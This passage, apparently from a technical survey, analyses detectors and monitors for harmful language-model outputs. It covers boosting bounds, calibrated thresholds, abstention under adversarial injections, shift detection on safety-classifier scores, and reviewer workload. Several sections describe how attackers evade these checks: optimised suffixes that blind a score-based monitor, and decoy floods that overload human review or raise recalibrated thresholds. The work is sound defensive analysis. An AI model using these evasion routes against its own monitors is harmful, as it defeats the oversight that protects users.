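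Without harmless examples in the updates, a detector can catch every new attack by learning to flag everything. *AdaptiveGuard* checked for this with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. On its 640 harmful and 314 harmless prompts, a detector that flagged everything would score 80%, if "harmful" counts as the positive class. The paper's detector scored 85% after its updates. A version that retrained the whole model caught all the new attacks but also scored 80%, so it may have learned little more than to flag everything.

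## What does a low error rate mean when harmful outputs are rare?

If 1,000 of a million outputs are harmful, a detector that never flags anything is wrong on only 0.1% of all outputs. A guarantee of at most 0.1% error would therefore allow a system to miss every harmful output. The online boosting bounds have this weakness because they count total mistakes, so a missed harmful output counts the same as a harmless one wrongly flagged.

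### Fifty misses in a million

Suppose a company wants to miss at most 50 of the 1,000 harmful outputs. The bound limits the total number of mistakes but not which outputs they fall on, so every mistake could be a miss. To guarantee at most 50 misses, the company has to keep total mistakes at or below 50, which is an error rate of ε = 0.00005 over the million outputs. With an edge of γ = 0.1, Online BBM's formula, (2/γ²) ln(1/ε), gives about 1,980 weak learners, roughly twice as many as for an error rate of 1%.

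The startup mistakes are a bigger obstacle than the number of learners. The first term of the bound uses up the allowance of 50, and the startup term, of order S/γ + 1/γ², is added to that. With an edge of 0.1, 1/γ² alone is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the earlier example with 135 learners and S = 50, the startup term was 900 mistakes, enough to miss 90% of the harmful outputs.

Adding learners doesn't reduce this term, but a larger edge does. With an edge γ of 0.2, the term is 5S + 25, which is below 50 if S is less than 5. Standard online algorithms have an excess loss S of order 1/γ, which is 5 here, so even an edge of 0.2 would hardly be enough.

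### A learner that always answers "harmless"

A learner that always predicts "harmless" has an edge of 0.499 on the raw traffic, almost the largest possible, but an edge of zero on a stream with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Combining many such learners is useless because their vote is always "harmless".

Online BBM's filtering can reveal learners that always answer "harmless". Suppose the booster has 921 learners, assumes an edge of 0.1, and every learner gives that answer. Each learner is wrong about every harmful output, so the booster passes a growing proportion of these outputs to later learners.

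| Learner | Harmful share of the outputs it trains on |
|---|---|
| 1st | 0.1% |
| 10th | 0.6% |
| 20th | 4.3% |
| 30th | 25% |
| 36th | 53% |

The learner's error rate equals the harmful share, so the learner has lost its edge by the 36th copy. The weak-learning condition therefore excludes this learner unless S is large. With S = 600, the condition allows 0.4 × 1,000 + 600 = 1,000 mistakes on the 1,000 harmful outputs, so a system of these learners could miss every attack without contradicting the theorem. The theorem's startup term would then be of order 6,000.

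### Weighting or rebalancing the stream

One remedy is to give harmful outputs more weight. Beygelzimer and colleagues allow each example to have an importance weight between 0 and 1. If harmful outputs have a weight of 1 and harmless ones 1/999, each group weighs 1,000 in total. The proof for Online BBM still works if we multiply each example's potential by its weight, and the bound becomes

misses + (false positives)/999 ≤ 2,000ε + startup term.

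The first term is now 50 when ε = 0.025, which takes about 740 learners instead of 1,980. But the startup term is as large as before, and it could all be missed attacks. If the system missed no attacks, the first term would also allow about 50,000 false positives, or 5% of the harmless outputs.

The startup term matters less as harmful outputs accumulate. With S = 100, it is of order 1,100, or 2.5% of 44,000 harmful outputs. At 1,000 harmful outputs a day, reaching 44,000 takes 44 days, and attackers may change their methods in that time.

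A company could instead train on a balanced stream, keeping all 1,000 harmful outputs and a random 1,000 of the harmless ones. This greatly reduces the training work, but it discards 99.9% of the harmless outputs, including most of the unusual ones that a detector is likely to flag wrongly. A false positive rate of 0.1% would produce only about one mistake among the remaining 1,000. The company also has to find the harmful outputs before it can balance the stream.

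Wang and Pineau (2013) describe another danger in *Online Bagging and Boosting for Imbalanced Data Streams*. Their online version of RUSBoost trains each learner on a rebalanced stream but measures its error on the original one. A learner that catches 95% of attacks and flags 60% of harmless outputs would have an error of 32.5% on a balanced stream but about 60% on the original. The booster would give it a negative vote weight and count its "harmful" votes as evidence that an output is harmless.

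Another of their algorithms, AdaC2, avoids this mismatch by using the same costs for the training weights and the measured error. In their tests on 18 datasets, it did better than RUSBoost, but bagging beat all the boosting methods. Their proof, like Oza's for ordinary online boosting, shows only that both algorithms approach their batch versions when the learners are naive Bayes classifiers, and it gives no mistake bound against an adversary.

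### Which guarantees can boosting improve?

If weak learners have an ordinary edge under every weighting, the booster can handle unequal error costs by including them in the weights, without any new theory. *Improved Multi-Class Cost-Sensitive Boosting via Estimation of the Minimum-Risk Class* (2016) shows this for two classes. But a cautious detector that catches some attacks and almost never flags a harmless output may be useful even without an ordinary edge.

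Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2024), in *Of Dice and Games*, worked out when boosting can improve such a learner. Suppose that, on every distribution of examples, its false positives make up at most a share a of all items and its misses at most a share b. They prove that a booster can turn every learner with this guarantee into an arbitrarily accurate classifier exactly when

√a + √b < 1.

Otherwise, a biased coin can meet the guarantee, so the guarantee is worthless for boosting.

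| False positives, share of all items | Misses, share of all items | √a + √b | Boostable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 1% | at most 64% | 0.90 | yes |
| at most 10% | at most 40% | 0.95 | yes |
| at most 25% | at most 25% | 1.00 | no |
| at most 10% | at most 50% | 1.02 | no |

These percentages are shares of all items, unlike the false positive and false negative rates used elsewhere. A learner that misses every attack in the raw traffic therefore has a miss share of only 0.1%. The guarantee is demanding because it must also hold on a distribution that contains only attacks, where a learner with a miss share of at most 64% must catch at least 36% of them.

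The square roots come from working out when random flagging can meet the guarantee. Suppose that a share q of the items is harmful and a coin flags each item with probability p. False positives are then p(1 − q) of all items, and misses are (1 − p)q. Some p keeps false positives within a and misses within b exactly when a/(1 − q) + b/q is at least 1. The smallest value of that sum over all q is (√a + √b)². So if √a + √b is at least 1, a suitable coin exists for every q, and a learner can choose one by estimating q from its training examples.

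When both limits are 25%, flagging each output at random with probability q always meets them. On the raw traffic, this would flag one output in 1,000 and miss about 999 of the 1,000 attacks.

The first row of the table shows how boosting works when the coin fails:

1. The booster sets the cost of a false positive at 1 and the cost of a miss at 1/8. The weak learner's average cost is then at most 0.01 + 0.64/8 = 0.09.
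2. With costs c and d, the best average cost a coin can guarantee without knowing q is cd/(c + d). Here that is 1/9, or about 0.111, so the learner beats the coin by 0.021.
3. The booster repeatedly raises the weights of misclassified examples, by more for costlier mistakes, and trains a new classifier each time. After enough rounds, the classifiers' average cost on every single training example is below 1/9.
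4. On a harmless output, the average cost is the share of classifiers that flag it, so fewer than 1/9 do. On a harmful one, it is 1/8 of the share that miss it, so fewer than 8/9 miss it and more than 1/9 flag it.
5. The final vote flags an output when more than 1/9 of the classifiers flag it, which labels every training example correctly.

A plain majority vote could miss many of these attacks. The penalty for a miss is lower than the penalty for a false positive, even though the company may care more about misses. The penalties don't need to match the company's priorities, because they only serve to find the right threshold, and both kinds of error disappear on the training set.

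The number of boosting rounds needed grows as ln(m) divided by the square of the weak detector's advantage over a coin flip, where m is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, 2,000 examples and an advantage of 0.021 require about 17,000 rounds, while an ordinary advantage of 0.1 would require about 760.

A learner may also have different guarantees on different distributions. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that, on every distribution, has either no false positives and a miss share of at most 50%, or no misses and a false-positive share of at most 50%. Boosting could improve a learner that always met the same one of these guarantees, since √0.5 is about 0.71. But a learner can meet one or the other just by giving every item the more common label, as the "always harmless" learner does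 on raw traffic.

In general, boosting works only if every weighted average of the possible guarantees also satisfies √a + √b < 1. Here the halfway point is 25% and 25%, where the sum is exactly 1, so the condition fails. The 2026 paper also gives an algorithm that searches for suitable costs as it runs, without needing to know the guarantees.

Neither paper has an online version. Both assume correctly labeled examples drawn independently from one fixed distribution. In the online theory of Jung and colleagues, the booster sends costs to the weak learners, but with two labels these reduce to example weights, and the learners still need an ordinary edge. Their explicit bound is on total mistakes, as is the one in *Logistic Regression* (2018), which improves on AdaBoost.OL. An online version for cautious detectors looks feasible, because an online booster already controls which examples each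 learner receives, but none of these papers proves a guarantee for one.

### Moving the threshold

A simpler approach is to keep the detector and change the score at which it flags. *ReGA* (2025), which describes a safeguard for language models, suggests two settings for this score. One gives the best overall classification on a labelled dataset, and the other passes every safe input in that dataset but misses more attacks.

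In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold so that one kind of error stays within a limit. To keep the average miss rate at or below 5%, a company would take n known harmful examples and choose a threshold at which (misses + 1)/(n + 1) is at most 5%. This requires at least 19 examples, and with exactly 19 the detector must catch them all. With 99 examples, it can miss up to four. Limiting the false positive rate to 0.1% in the same way requires at least 999 harmless examples.

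These limits hold on average over possible sets of calibration examples. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the company would need at least 59 harmful examples with no misses.

The method limits one error rate, but the other depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless outputs. When Schirmer and colleagues limited false alarms on one set of test conversations, a monitor based on the safety classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of the harmful conversations.

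A good ranking score doesn't show that a detector is useful either, as *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out. Suppose every harmful output scores higher than 99% of the harmless ones but lower than the remaining 1%. A randomly chosen harmful output then outranks a randomly chosen harmless one 99% of the time. But 9,990 harmless outputs score higher than any attack, so a threshold with a false positive rate of 0.1% catches no attacks.

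The limits also hold only if the calibration examples come from the same distribution as the live traffic. A company could set a separate threshold for each known type of input and use the most cautious one, but *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (2026) notes that this gives no formal guarantee for unseen types. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) argues that existing methods cannot certify the error rate at every round of a stream that keeps adapting.

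In *OSCS*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues propose a method that needs no malicious examples for calibration and keeps the "false acceptance rate" on a live stream from exceeding a target by more than a small amount. If that rate means the malicious share of all accepted inputs, as their method suggests, accepting everything would meet a 1% target on traffic where only 0.1% is malicious.

### Review load

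Suppose a company handles a million outputs a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and a person spends two minutes on each flagged output. The table compares three invented settings.

| | 1% false positives, 95% of attacks caught | 0.1% false positives, 95% caught | 0.1% false positives, 70% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless outputs flagged | 9,990 | 999 | 999 |
| Harmful outputs flagged | 950 | 950 | 700 |
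| Harmful outputs missed | 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Harmful share of flags | 8.7% | 49% | 41% |
| Review time per day | 365 hours | 65 hours | 57 hours |

With a 1% false positive rate, the company needs about 46 reviewers working eight-hour days, and more than 90% of the outputs they review are harmless. If only 100 outputs a day were harmful, the workload would be almost the same, but less than 1% of the flags would be correct.

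Reducing false positives to 0.1% without missing more attacks requires a better detector. Raising the threshold on the same detector usually means missing more attacks, as in the last column. The setting in the first column catches 250 more harmful outputs a day than the one in the last, but it requires 9,241 more reviews, or about 74 minutes of work for each additional harmful output caught. That may be worthwhile for stopping instructions for a weapon, but probably not for stopping spam.

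## Can the system notice an unfamiliar attack and abstain?

An adversary can make a threshold detector wrong every time by always sending an input whose score is midway between the highest score labelled harmless so far and the lowest labelled harmful, because the detector has to answer before it knows where the threshold is. A detector that may abstain can avoid all of these mistakes by classifying only inputs that score outside that gap. If the two scores are 0.5 and 0.75, for example, it sends anything between them to a human or a stricter check.

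A system that abstains on everything also makes no mistakes, so a useful guarantee has to limit unnecessary abstentions too. The threshold detector rarely abstains on ordinary traffic. If ordinary scores are independent samples from one distribution, the i-th score has at most a 2/i chance of falling in the gap. Correctly labelled inputs from an attacker can only narrow the gap. Over a million ordinary outputs, the detector therefore abstains at most about 28 times on average.

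### Free abstentions on injected inputs

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) turned this idea into a general model. One fixed rule labels every input correctly. In each round, the learner receives either a clean input, drawn independently from one fixed distribution, or an input that the adversary has injected, and nobody tells it which. The learner answers "harmful" or "harmless" or abstains, and then sees the true label. The model counts two kinds of error:

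- misclassifications, which are wrong answers on any input
- wrongful abstentions, which are abstentions on clean inputs

Abstaining on an injected input costs nothing, so the adversary can inject as many as it likes without weakening the guarantee.

The 2023 algorithm assumes that the clean distribution is known. It keeps a list of the rules that fit all the labels so far, and measures uncertainty by the chance that these rules could label a few random clean inputs in every possible way. For each new input, it calculates how much uncertainty would remain under each label. If most of it would remain under either label, the algorithm abstains. Otherwise it answers with the label that would leave more uncertainty, so a wrong answer always removes a large part of it. Wrong answers can therefore happen only a limited number of times, and the total number of errors is of order d² ln T for a class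 of VC dimension d.

### AbstainBoost

A company does not know the exact distribution of its harmless traffic, and its logs already contain attacks. Yu and Blanchard designed AbstainBoost for this case. It creates a weak learner for every possible labelling of every set of rounds up to a certain size. Each learner treats its own rounds as clean and estimates uncertainty from those inputs. The rounds are not all clean for nearly all of the learners, but one learner has exactly the first clean rounds and their true labels. With a precision setting of ε, that learner makes fewer than 5d² ln(1/ε) mistakes and wrongly abstains on at most 18εT outputs on average.

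These weak learners do not need an edge over random guessing. AbstainBoost needs only one good learner among them, and the proof shows that it exists. The procedure for combining them works as follows:

1. It removes a learner once that learner has made M mistakes.
2. It ignores the first s answers of each remaining learner. A learner that answers only a few times could be wrong every time and still stay below M mistakes, but one that answers far more than M times must be right about most of them.
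3. If enough learners still have an answer, it takes a majority vote. It runs this vote with many values of s and combines the results in a weighted vote.
4. If too few learners have an answer, it ignores more of their early answers and repeats the vote with a lower requirement, roughly halving it each time. It abstains only when no answers are left.

Ignoring more early answers reduces mistakes but adds abstentions. Yu and Blanchard prove that, for any α between 0 and 1/3, AbstainBoost can keep misclassifications to order T^(3α) and wrongful abstentions to order d²T^(1−α), up to logarithmic factors. The table shows these bounds for a million outputs, without constants.

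| α | Misclassifications | Wrongful abstentions, d = 1 | Wrongful abstentions, d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 32 | 316,000 | no guarantee |
| 1/6 | 1,000 | 100,000 | no guarantee |
| 1/4 | 31,600 | 31,600 | 791,000 |
| 1/3 | no guarantee | 10,000 | 250,000 |

"No guarantee" means that the limit is at least a million. At α = 1/4 and d = 1, each kind of error affects about 3.2% of the outputs. At the same α, the limit on wrongful abstentions exceeds the length of the stream when d is 6 or more.

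The omitted logarithmic factor, (ln T)^(5/3), is about 80 for a million outputs. With this factor included, the limit at α = 1/4 becomes meaningful only after about 465 million outputs, even for d = 1. AbstainBoost shows that such a guarantee is possible, but it is not a practical design because it would need more than 10^6,000 weak learners for a stream of a million outputs.

### The best possible trade-off

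Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues found a better algorithm that needs no weak learners (*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, 2026). Over T outputs, it makes on the order of T^α misclassifications and dT^(1−α) wrongful abstentions. With α = 1/2 and d = 1, that is about 1,000 of each in a million outputs, ignoring constants.

The algorithm looks for sets of past examples that remain unsettled, meaning that the rules in the class could still give those examples any combination of labels while fitting the labels of all the other examples. It then computes a potential by adding up β^k for every unsettled set of k examples, where β is a small number that the user chooses. The empty set adds 1. The algorithm abstains on a new output only if each label would leave more than three quarters of the potential. Otherwise it answers with the label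 that would leave more.

A mistake therefore multiplies the potential by at most 3/4, and any other round multiplies it by at most 1 + β. The potential never falls below 1, so M mistakes in T rounds must satisfy

(3/4)^M × (1 + β)^(T − M) ≥ 1.

With β = 0.001 and a million outputs, M is at most about 3,460.

The limit on wrongful abstentions depends on the clean inputs arriving in random order. In any history, if we moved each example to the end in turn, the learner would abstain on at most about 2d/β of them. The i-th clean input is equally likely to be any of the first i clean inputs, so the learner abstains on it with probability at most about 2d/(βi). These bounds have explicit constants, so we can calculate them for a million outputs, with β = √(d/T).

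| VC dimension | Misclassifications, at most | Wrongful abstentions, at most on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,500 (0.35%) | 14,500 (1.4%) |
| 10 | 10,900 (1.1%) | 38,700 (3.9%) |
| 4,001 (a linear probe with 4,000 weights) | 176,000 (18%) | 437,000 (44%) |

The figures are for the simple version of the algorithm. The final version gives older examples more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor from the abstention bound. Neither version is practical for complex classes, because with d = 10, a million examples contain about 10^53 sets of ten that might be unsettled.

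Blanchard and colleagues prove much lower limits for a learner that knows the clean distribution. With d = 10 and a million outputs, such a learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two wrongful abstentions. Reliable information about ordinary traffic therefore helps a great deal in this model.

Without that information, no algorithm can do much better than the bounds of order √T. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves this with a class of VC dimension 1. For a million outputs, the stream in the proof has about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 outputs each. Each block draws from its own set of about 1,000 prompts, exactly one of which is harmful. One block, chosen at random, is clean traffic, and the adversary injects all the others. Since the learner can't tell which block is clean, each abstention has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongful.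 Until the harmful prompt in a block has appeared, an answer on an unseen prompt also has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The errors therefore total on the order of 1,000 whatever the learner does.

Yu and Blanchard extended this to the whole trade-off. For every α between 0 and 1, some oblivious adversary forces a learner to make at least T^α/32 misclassifications or T^(1−α)/2 wrongful abstentions on average. Blanchard and colleagues added the dependence on d, which shows that their algorithm is optimal up to a constant factor against an oblivious adversary.

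### Missing labels and adaptive attackers

Both teams also study censored labels, where the learner sees the true label only if it answers. AbstainBoost's bounds keep the same powers of T, but for oblivious adversaries the factor d² in the abstention bound becomes d^(10/3). The later algorithm does almost as well as with full labels, because it learns only from its mistakes, and it always sees the label after a mistake because it can make one only by answering.

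In a safety deployment, the missing labels are usually those for outputs the system classified. A reviewer labels the outputs on which it abstained, but nobody checks most of the rest. Neither theorem covers this case, since a learner cannot correct its wrong answers without feedback on them.

The guarantees are weaker for adaptive attackers. The argument about random order fails because an adaptive attacker chooses injections after seeing earlier clean inputs, so reordering those inputs would also change the attack. Yu and Blanchard cover adaptive attackers only for classes with a finite "reduction dimension", such as linear rules. In these classes, a limited number of labelled examples can narrow the class down in relatively few different ways, as measured on any set of test inputs.

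For linear rules with p features, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the misclassifications to order T^α + p⁵ ln⁵T and the wrongful abstentions to order p⁵T^(1−α) ln⁵T. With ten features and a million outputs, p⁵ ln⁵T alone is about 5 × 10¹⁰, which is more than the number of outputs, so the bound has no practical value at that scale. For linear rules with two features, Edelman and Goel give a bound of order T^(2/3), or 10,000 errors in a million outputs before constants and logarithms. It is not known whether any algorithm can handle adaptive attackers for every class of finite VC dimension.

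All these results also assume that clean traffic never changes. If ordinary users start writing longer prompts, those prompts count as injections under the theorem, so the learner may abstain on them without violating its guarantee.

### Testing for a lost edge

A company that relies on boosting could instead keep answering and test whether its weak learners still have an edge. Suppose a learner should have an error rate of 45% and the company wants to rule out 50%. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the true rate is 50%, the chance that n randomly chosen items show a rate of 45% or less is at most e^(−2n × 0.05²). This equals 5% when

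n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 599.

About 600 labelled items are therefore enough for 95% confidence if the learner passes. But a learner whose true rate is exactly 45% would fail about half the time, because its measured rate is as likely to be above 45% as below. To keep the chance of each wrong conclusion below 5%, the company could put the cut-off at 47.5%, which takes about 2,400 items. These figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative, and a normal approximation gives roughly 270 and 1,080. Smaller edges take many more items. Telling 48% from 50% takes about 3,750 by the same calculation that gave 600.

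Repeated testing also raises the number of items needed. If the company tests every week for a year and wants at most a 5% chance of ever passing a learner whose error rate is 50%, it needs about 1,390 items each week. Other methods allow continuous checks. The software library MAPIE raises an alarm once the lower confidence bound on a model's error passes a chosen limit, but it needs some labels. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) also monitors a model's risk as its inputs change. The method in *WATCH* adapts to mild shifts in the inputs while controlling false alarms.

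The test items must come from the weighted stream, the examples that the booster passes to the learner, because the weak-learning condition applies to those examples. The learner that always answers "harmless" would pass any test on raw traffic, but in the earlier example its 36th copy was wrong about 53% of the examples it received.

Sampling from the weighted stream takes extra reviews. An example's weight depends on how many earlier learners classified it correctly, so the booster can't calculate it until a reviewer has labelled the example. If the booster then keeps one in 20 of these examples, a test with 600 items takes 12,000 reviews. Several learners can share the same reviewed outputs, but each needs its own weighted sample.

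### Watching the scores

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that needs no labels because it uses only the detector's scores. The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with an equal number from the start of the stream. For each score, it calculates the share of prompts at or below that score in each group. It raises an alarm when the largest difference between the two shares, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, exceeds a threshold. Leong set this threshold using 50 streams without a shift.

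The main experiment had 800 runs, covering four detectors, five kinds of shift, two window lengths and 20 random seeds. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts and continued with 300 shifted ones. A run counted as a detection if the monitor raised an alarm after the shift began and raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The monitor detected the shift in 694 runs, or 86.8%. The other 106 runs had false alarms, either before the shift or in the matching stream.

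With a window of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The next table gives each detector's average delay, in prompts, over both window lengths.

| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long contexts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Known jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
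| Optimised suffixes | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

These delays are short partly because the test was easy. Most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so the stream changed abruptly from entirely harmless to mostly harmful. The results show that the monitor can detect a large change in scores, but they don't show whether it can detect a loss of accuracy. In two thirds of the long-context prompts, the software cut off the text before the harmful passage began, so the monitor was reacting to harmless text.

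A real attack would usually be a small part of the traffic. In a simulation with one detector, the monitor caught 80% of attacks only when they made up at least 20% of the stream. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, took about 930 prompts to catch attacks that made up 4% of the stream. If 0.1% of a company's outputs are normally harmful, an attacker could increase that share tenfold, to 1%, and still be well below 4%.

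Another problem is false alarms, which occurred in 2% to 9.5% of the streams of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the detector. A million outputs contain 2,000 stretches of that length, so a company with that much daily traffic might get 40 to 190 false alarms a day. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from several sources, including code and creative writing, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on similar mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The false alarm rate for CUSUM barely changed in one run of the experiment but rose to 100% in a second run of the same experiment.

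The monitor does worst against attacks that fool the detector whose scores it tracks. Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa label them harmless. The monitor on DeBERTa missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because a successful attack gets the same low scores as harmless traffic. A check that doesn't use the detector's scores, such as Piet and colleagues' active monitoring, avoids this problem.

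### When adaptation fails after an alarm

Leong also tested conformal prediction as a way for the system to abstain after an alarm. This method uses labelled calibration examples to produce a set of plausible labels for each new prompt. The target coverage, meaning how often the set contains the true label, was 90%. The system abstains if the set contains both labels or neither.

The coverage guarantee depends on new prompts resembling the calibration examples, so after an alarm the system gives more weight to calibration examples that look like the new prompts. It computes these weights from the output of a small classifier, which it trains to tell old prompts from new ones using the detector's internal representation of each prompt.

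This failed for three of the four detectors. The representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the small classifier could separate the old prompts from the new ones perfectly. Every calibration example then looked completely unlike the new prompts and got the same minimum weight, so the system had in effect not adapted. On paraphrased prompts, Llama Guard's coverage fell by 71.5 percentage points, and reweighting restored only 1.5 points. Reweighting did work for DeBERTa, raising its coverage on the same prompts from 39.5% to 78.5%.

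Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage on known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure its effect on the other shifts. Leong also did not report how often the system abstained, so the higher coverage might have come with many more abstentions.

### Monitoring particular harms

A monitor that covers all traffic can miss a change in one kind of harm. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines five kinds of monitor for toxic comments. They track the wording of all comments, attacks on people's identity, the model's uncertainty, its toxicity scores, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. An alarm from any of them triggers an update.

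The update uses 800 labelled examples. The system selects 280 toxic comments that the model is likely to miss, 200 that concern identity, 200 harmless comments that the model is likely to flag, and 120 that it is uncertain about. If the data have no identity labels, other high-priority examples fill those places.

In one experiment, the model was trained on older comments from the Civil Comments dataset and tested on comments from 2017. The wording monitor measured a difference of 0.08, far below its threshold of 0.30. But the share of identity attacks had risen by 3.3 percentage points and the share of missed toxic comments by 1.2, and both increases set off alarms. The other experiment moved a model from one dataset to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers. The wording monitor measured 0.28, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught this shift.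 The monitors for uncertainty, predicted toxicity and missed comments all raised alarms.

The next table shows the effect of the updates. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy, detection rate and share of missed comments.

| Test | Toxic caught before | Toxic caught after | Harmless flagged before | Harmless flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 84.5% | 87.8% | 22% | 21% |
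| DynaHate | 71.1% | 85.2% | 63% | 71% |

After the update, the model caught more toxic comments on Civil Comments without flagging more harmless ones. On DynaHate, it flagged most harmless comments before the update and more afterwards, which would make it useless in practice.

Xin and colleagues report that updating the detector on their selected examples caught more toxic comments than updating it on 800 random examples with balanced labels, which caught 85.0% and 81.7%. However, the published figures imply that about 33% of the Civil Comments items were toxic in the test of the random update, compared with 50% in the other tests. The implied shares for DynaHate also differ, at 43% and 55%. The comparison may therefore have used different test items, although the paper says they were the same.

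The monitor for missed comments uses true labels, which were available because the experiments ran on existing datasets. For live traffic, Xin and colleagues suggest delayed reviews or disagreement between models as substitutes, but they did not test these or measure the cost of human review.

### Forcing the system to abstain

An attacker who can't make the system give a wrong answer may still be able to make it abstain. In the abstention theorems, abstentions caused by an attacker carry no penalty. Blanchard and colleagues motivate that choice with the example of a processor that guesses which branch of a program to run next. If it abstains, it waits for the real result, as it would have done without guessing. Yu and Blanchard also mention content moderation and human review as uses, but in those settings each abstention takes up a reviewer's time or blocks a user's request.

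Forced abstentions can far outnumber the mistakes they prevent. With 16-bit scores, the best threshold detector makes at most 16 mistakes if it answers every time. A detector that abstains until it is certain makes no mistakes, but an attacker can send all 65,536 possible scores in increasing order. If nearly all of them are harmless, the detector abstains on almost every one.

An attacker can overload a review team in the same way. If each review takes two minutes, 10,000 unfamiliar prompts a day would keep about 42 reviewers busy. The prompts don't have to be harmful. In Leong's tests, DeBERTa scored 62% of harmless creative-writing prompts above its "unsafe" threshold, so suitable decoys are easy to find.

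Suppose the team can review 2,000 outputs a day and the system abstains on 12,000. If the company lets the other 10,000 through, about five out of six real attacks among the 12,000 succeed. If it blocks them, none of these attacks gets through, but harmless users with unusual requests lose access for as long as the flood of abstentions continues. The company could limit how many abstentions each account can cause, but an attacker could use more accounts.

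Decoys can also set off a monitor like Leong's. If the company then treats them as ordinary traffic and recalibrates the monitor, the new threshold may be too high to detect the real attack that follows.

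## Does combining detectors make them harder to evade?

A detector can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still be easy to evade, because a small change to a harmful input may get it through. Blum, Montasser and colleagues prove in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* (2022) that boosting can also reduce this weakness. If a learning algorithm produces accurate classifiers that withstand small changes on only 10% of inputs, their method can combine them into one that withstands such changes on 90% or more.

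### Boosting robustness instead of accuracy

The perturbation set of an input x, written U(x), contains every altered version of x that an attacker might send in its place. For an image, it could be all images within distance r of the original. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs x for which it labels every version in U(x) correctly. A single mislabeled version counts as a failure because the attacker chooses which version to send.

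A majority vote may not help when robust accuracy is low. If an attacker can fool each of 101 classifiers on 90% of inputs, about 91 of them can be fooled individually on a typical input, and one alteration may fool most of them at once. Ordinary boosting works when robust accuracy is above 50%, because the classifiers are then weak learners in the usual sense, except that the booster counts robust errors instead of ordinary ones.

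For lower robustness, Blum and colleagues replace the vote with a cascade:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary examples. It is robust on some share β (beta) of the inputs, here 10%.
2. Discard the examples on which this classifier is robust, and train a second classifier on the rest.
3. Repeat, each time keeping only the examples on which no earlier classifier is robust.
4. To label a new input z, take the classifiers in order. For each one, check every original that an attacker could have altered into z. If the classifier gives all those originals the same label, announce that label. Otherwise the classifier abstains and the next one takes over.

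Each round protects at least 10% of the inputs that were still unprotected. After 30 rounds, at most 0.9³⁰ = 4.2% remain unprotected, and the proof counts all of them as errors. The other errors come from classifiers that mislabel the original input. If each classifier mislabels at most 0.5% of the inputs it handles in its round, these errors add up to at most 5%, so robust accuracy is above 90%.

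Reaching a robust error of ε takes ln(2/ε)/β rounds, and each classifier may mislabel at most a share βε/2 of unaltered inputs. For 99% robust accuracy with β = 10%, that means 53 rounds and an error of at most 0.05% per classifier. These classifiers are weak only in their robustness, since an error of 0.05% is an edge of 0.4995 by the earlier definition. A second version of the method adds a layer of ordinary boosting and allows each classifier an error of β/6, or 1.7% in this example, whatever the target accuracy.

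### Twice the attacker's reach

To be certain to answer, a classifier must also give the same label to every input within twice the attacker's reach of the original, because in step 4 the system receives only z, not the original. Suppose inputs are points on a line, the original is at 0, and an attacker can move it by up to 1. A z of 1 could have come from any original between 0 and 2, and a z of −1 from any original between −2 and 0. The classifier is therefore certain to answer only if it gives the same label to everything from −2 to 2.

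In general, a classifier has to be robust on the set U⁻¹(U)(x) of all inputs that share an altered version with x. If an attacker can alter an image by up to a distance r, this set contains the images within 2r of x.

Blum and colleagues prove that the larger set is necessary. For one class of rules they construct, a learner makes no errors on unaltered inputs and is robust on half of them under the original set U, but no learner can guarantee robust accuracy above 50%. Conversely, they show how to turn any learner with high robust accuracy under U into one that is robust on nearly half of inputs under the larger set, so the two abilities are equivalent.

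They also ran small experiments with linear classifiers, including one on telling odd handwritten digits from even ones. In that experiment, two rounds of boosting raised robust accuracy from 73.9% to 80.05% for small alterations and from 48.1% to 70.12% for alterations twice as large.

*On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) gives a thought experiment in which a weighted vote is much more robust than any of its members. In initial tests on realistic data, however, voting rarely improved robustness by much. Such gains are hard to achieve because the members must differ enough to make up for one another's errors but still agree often enough to win the vote.

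### Why rewording doesn't fit the theorem

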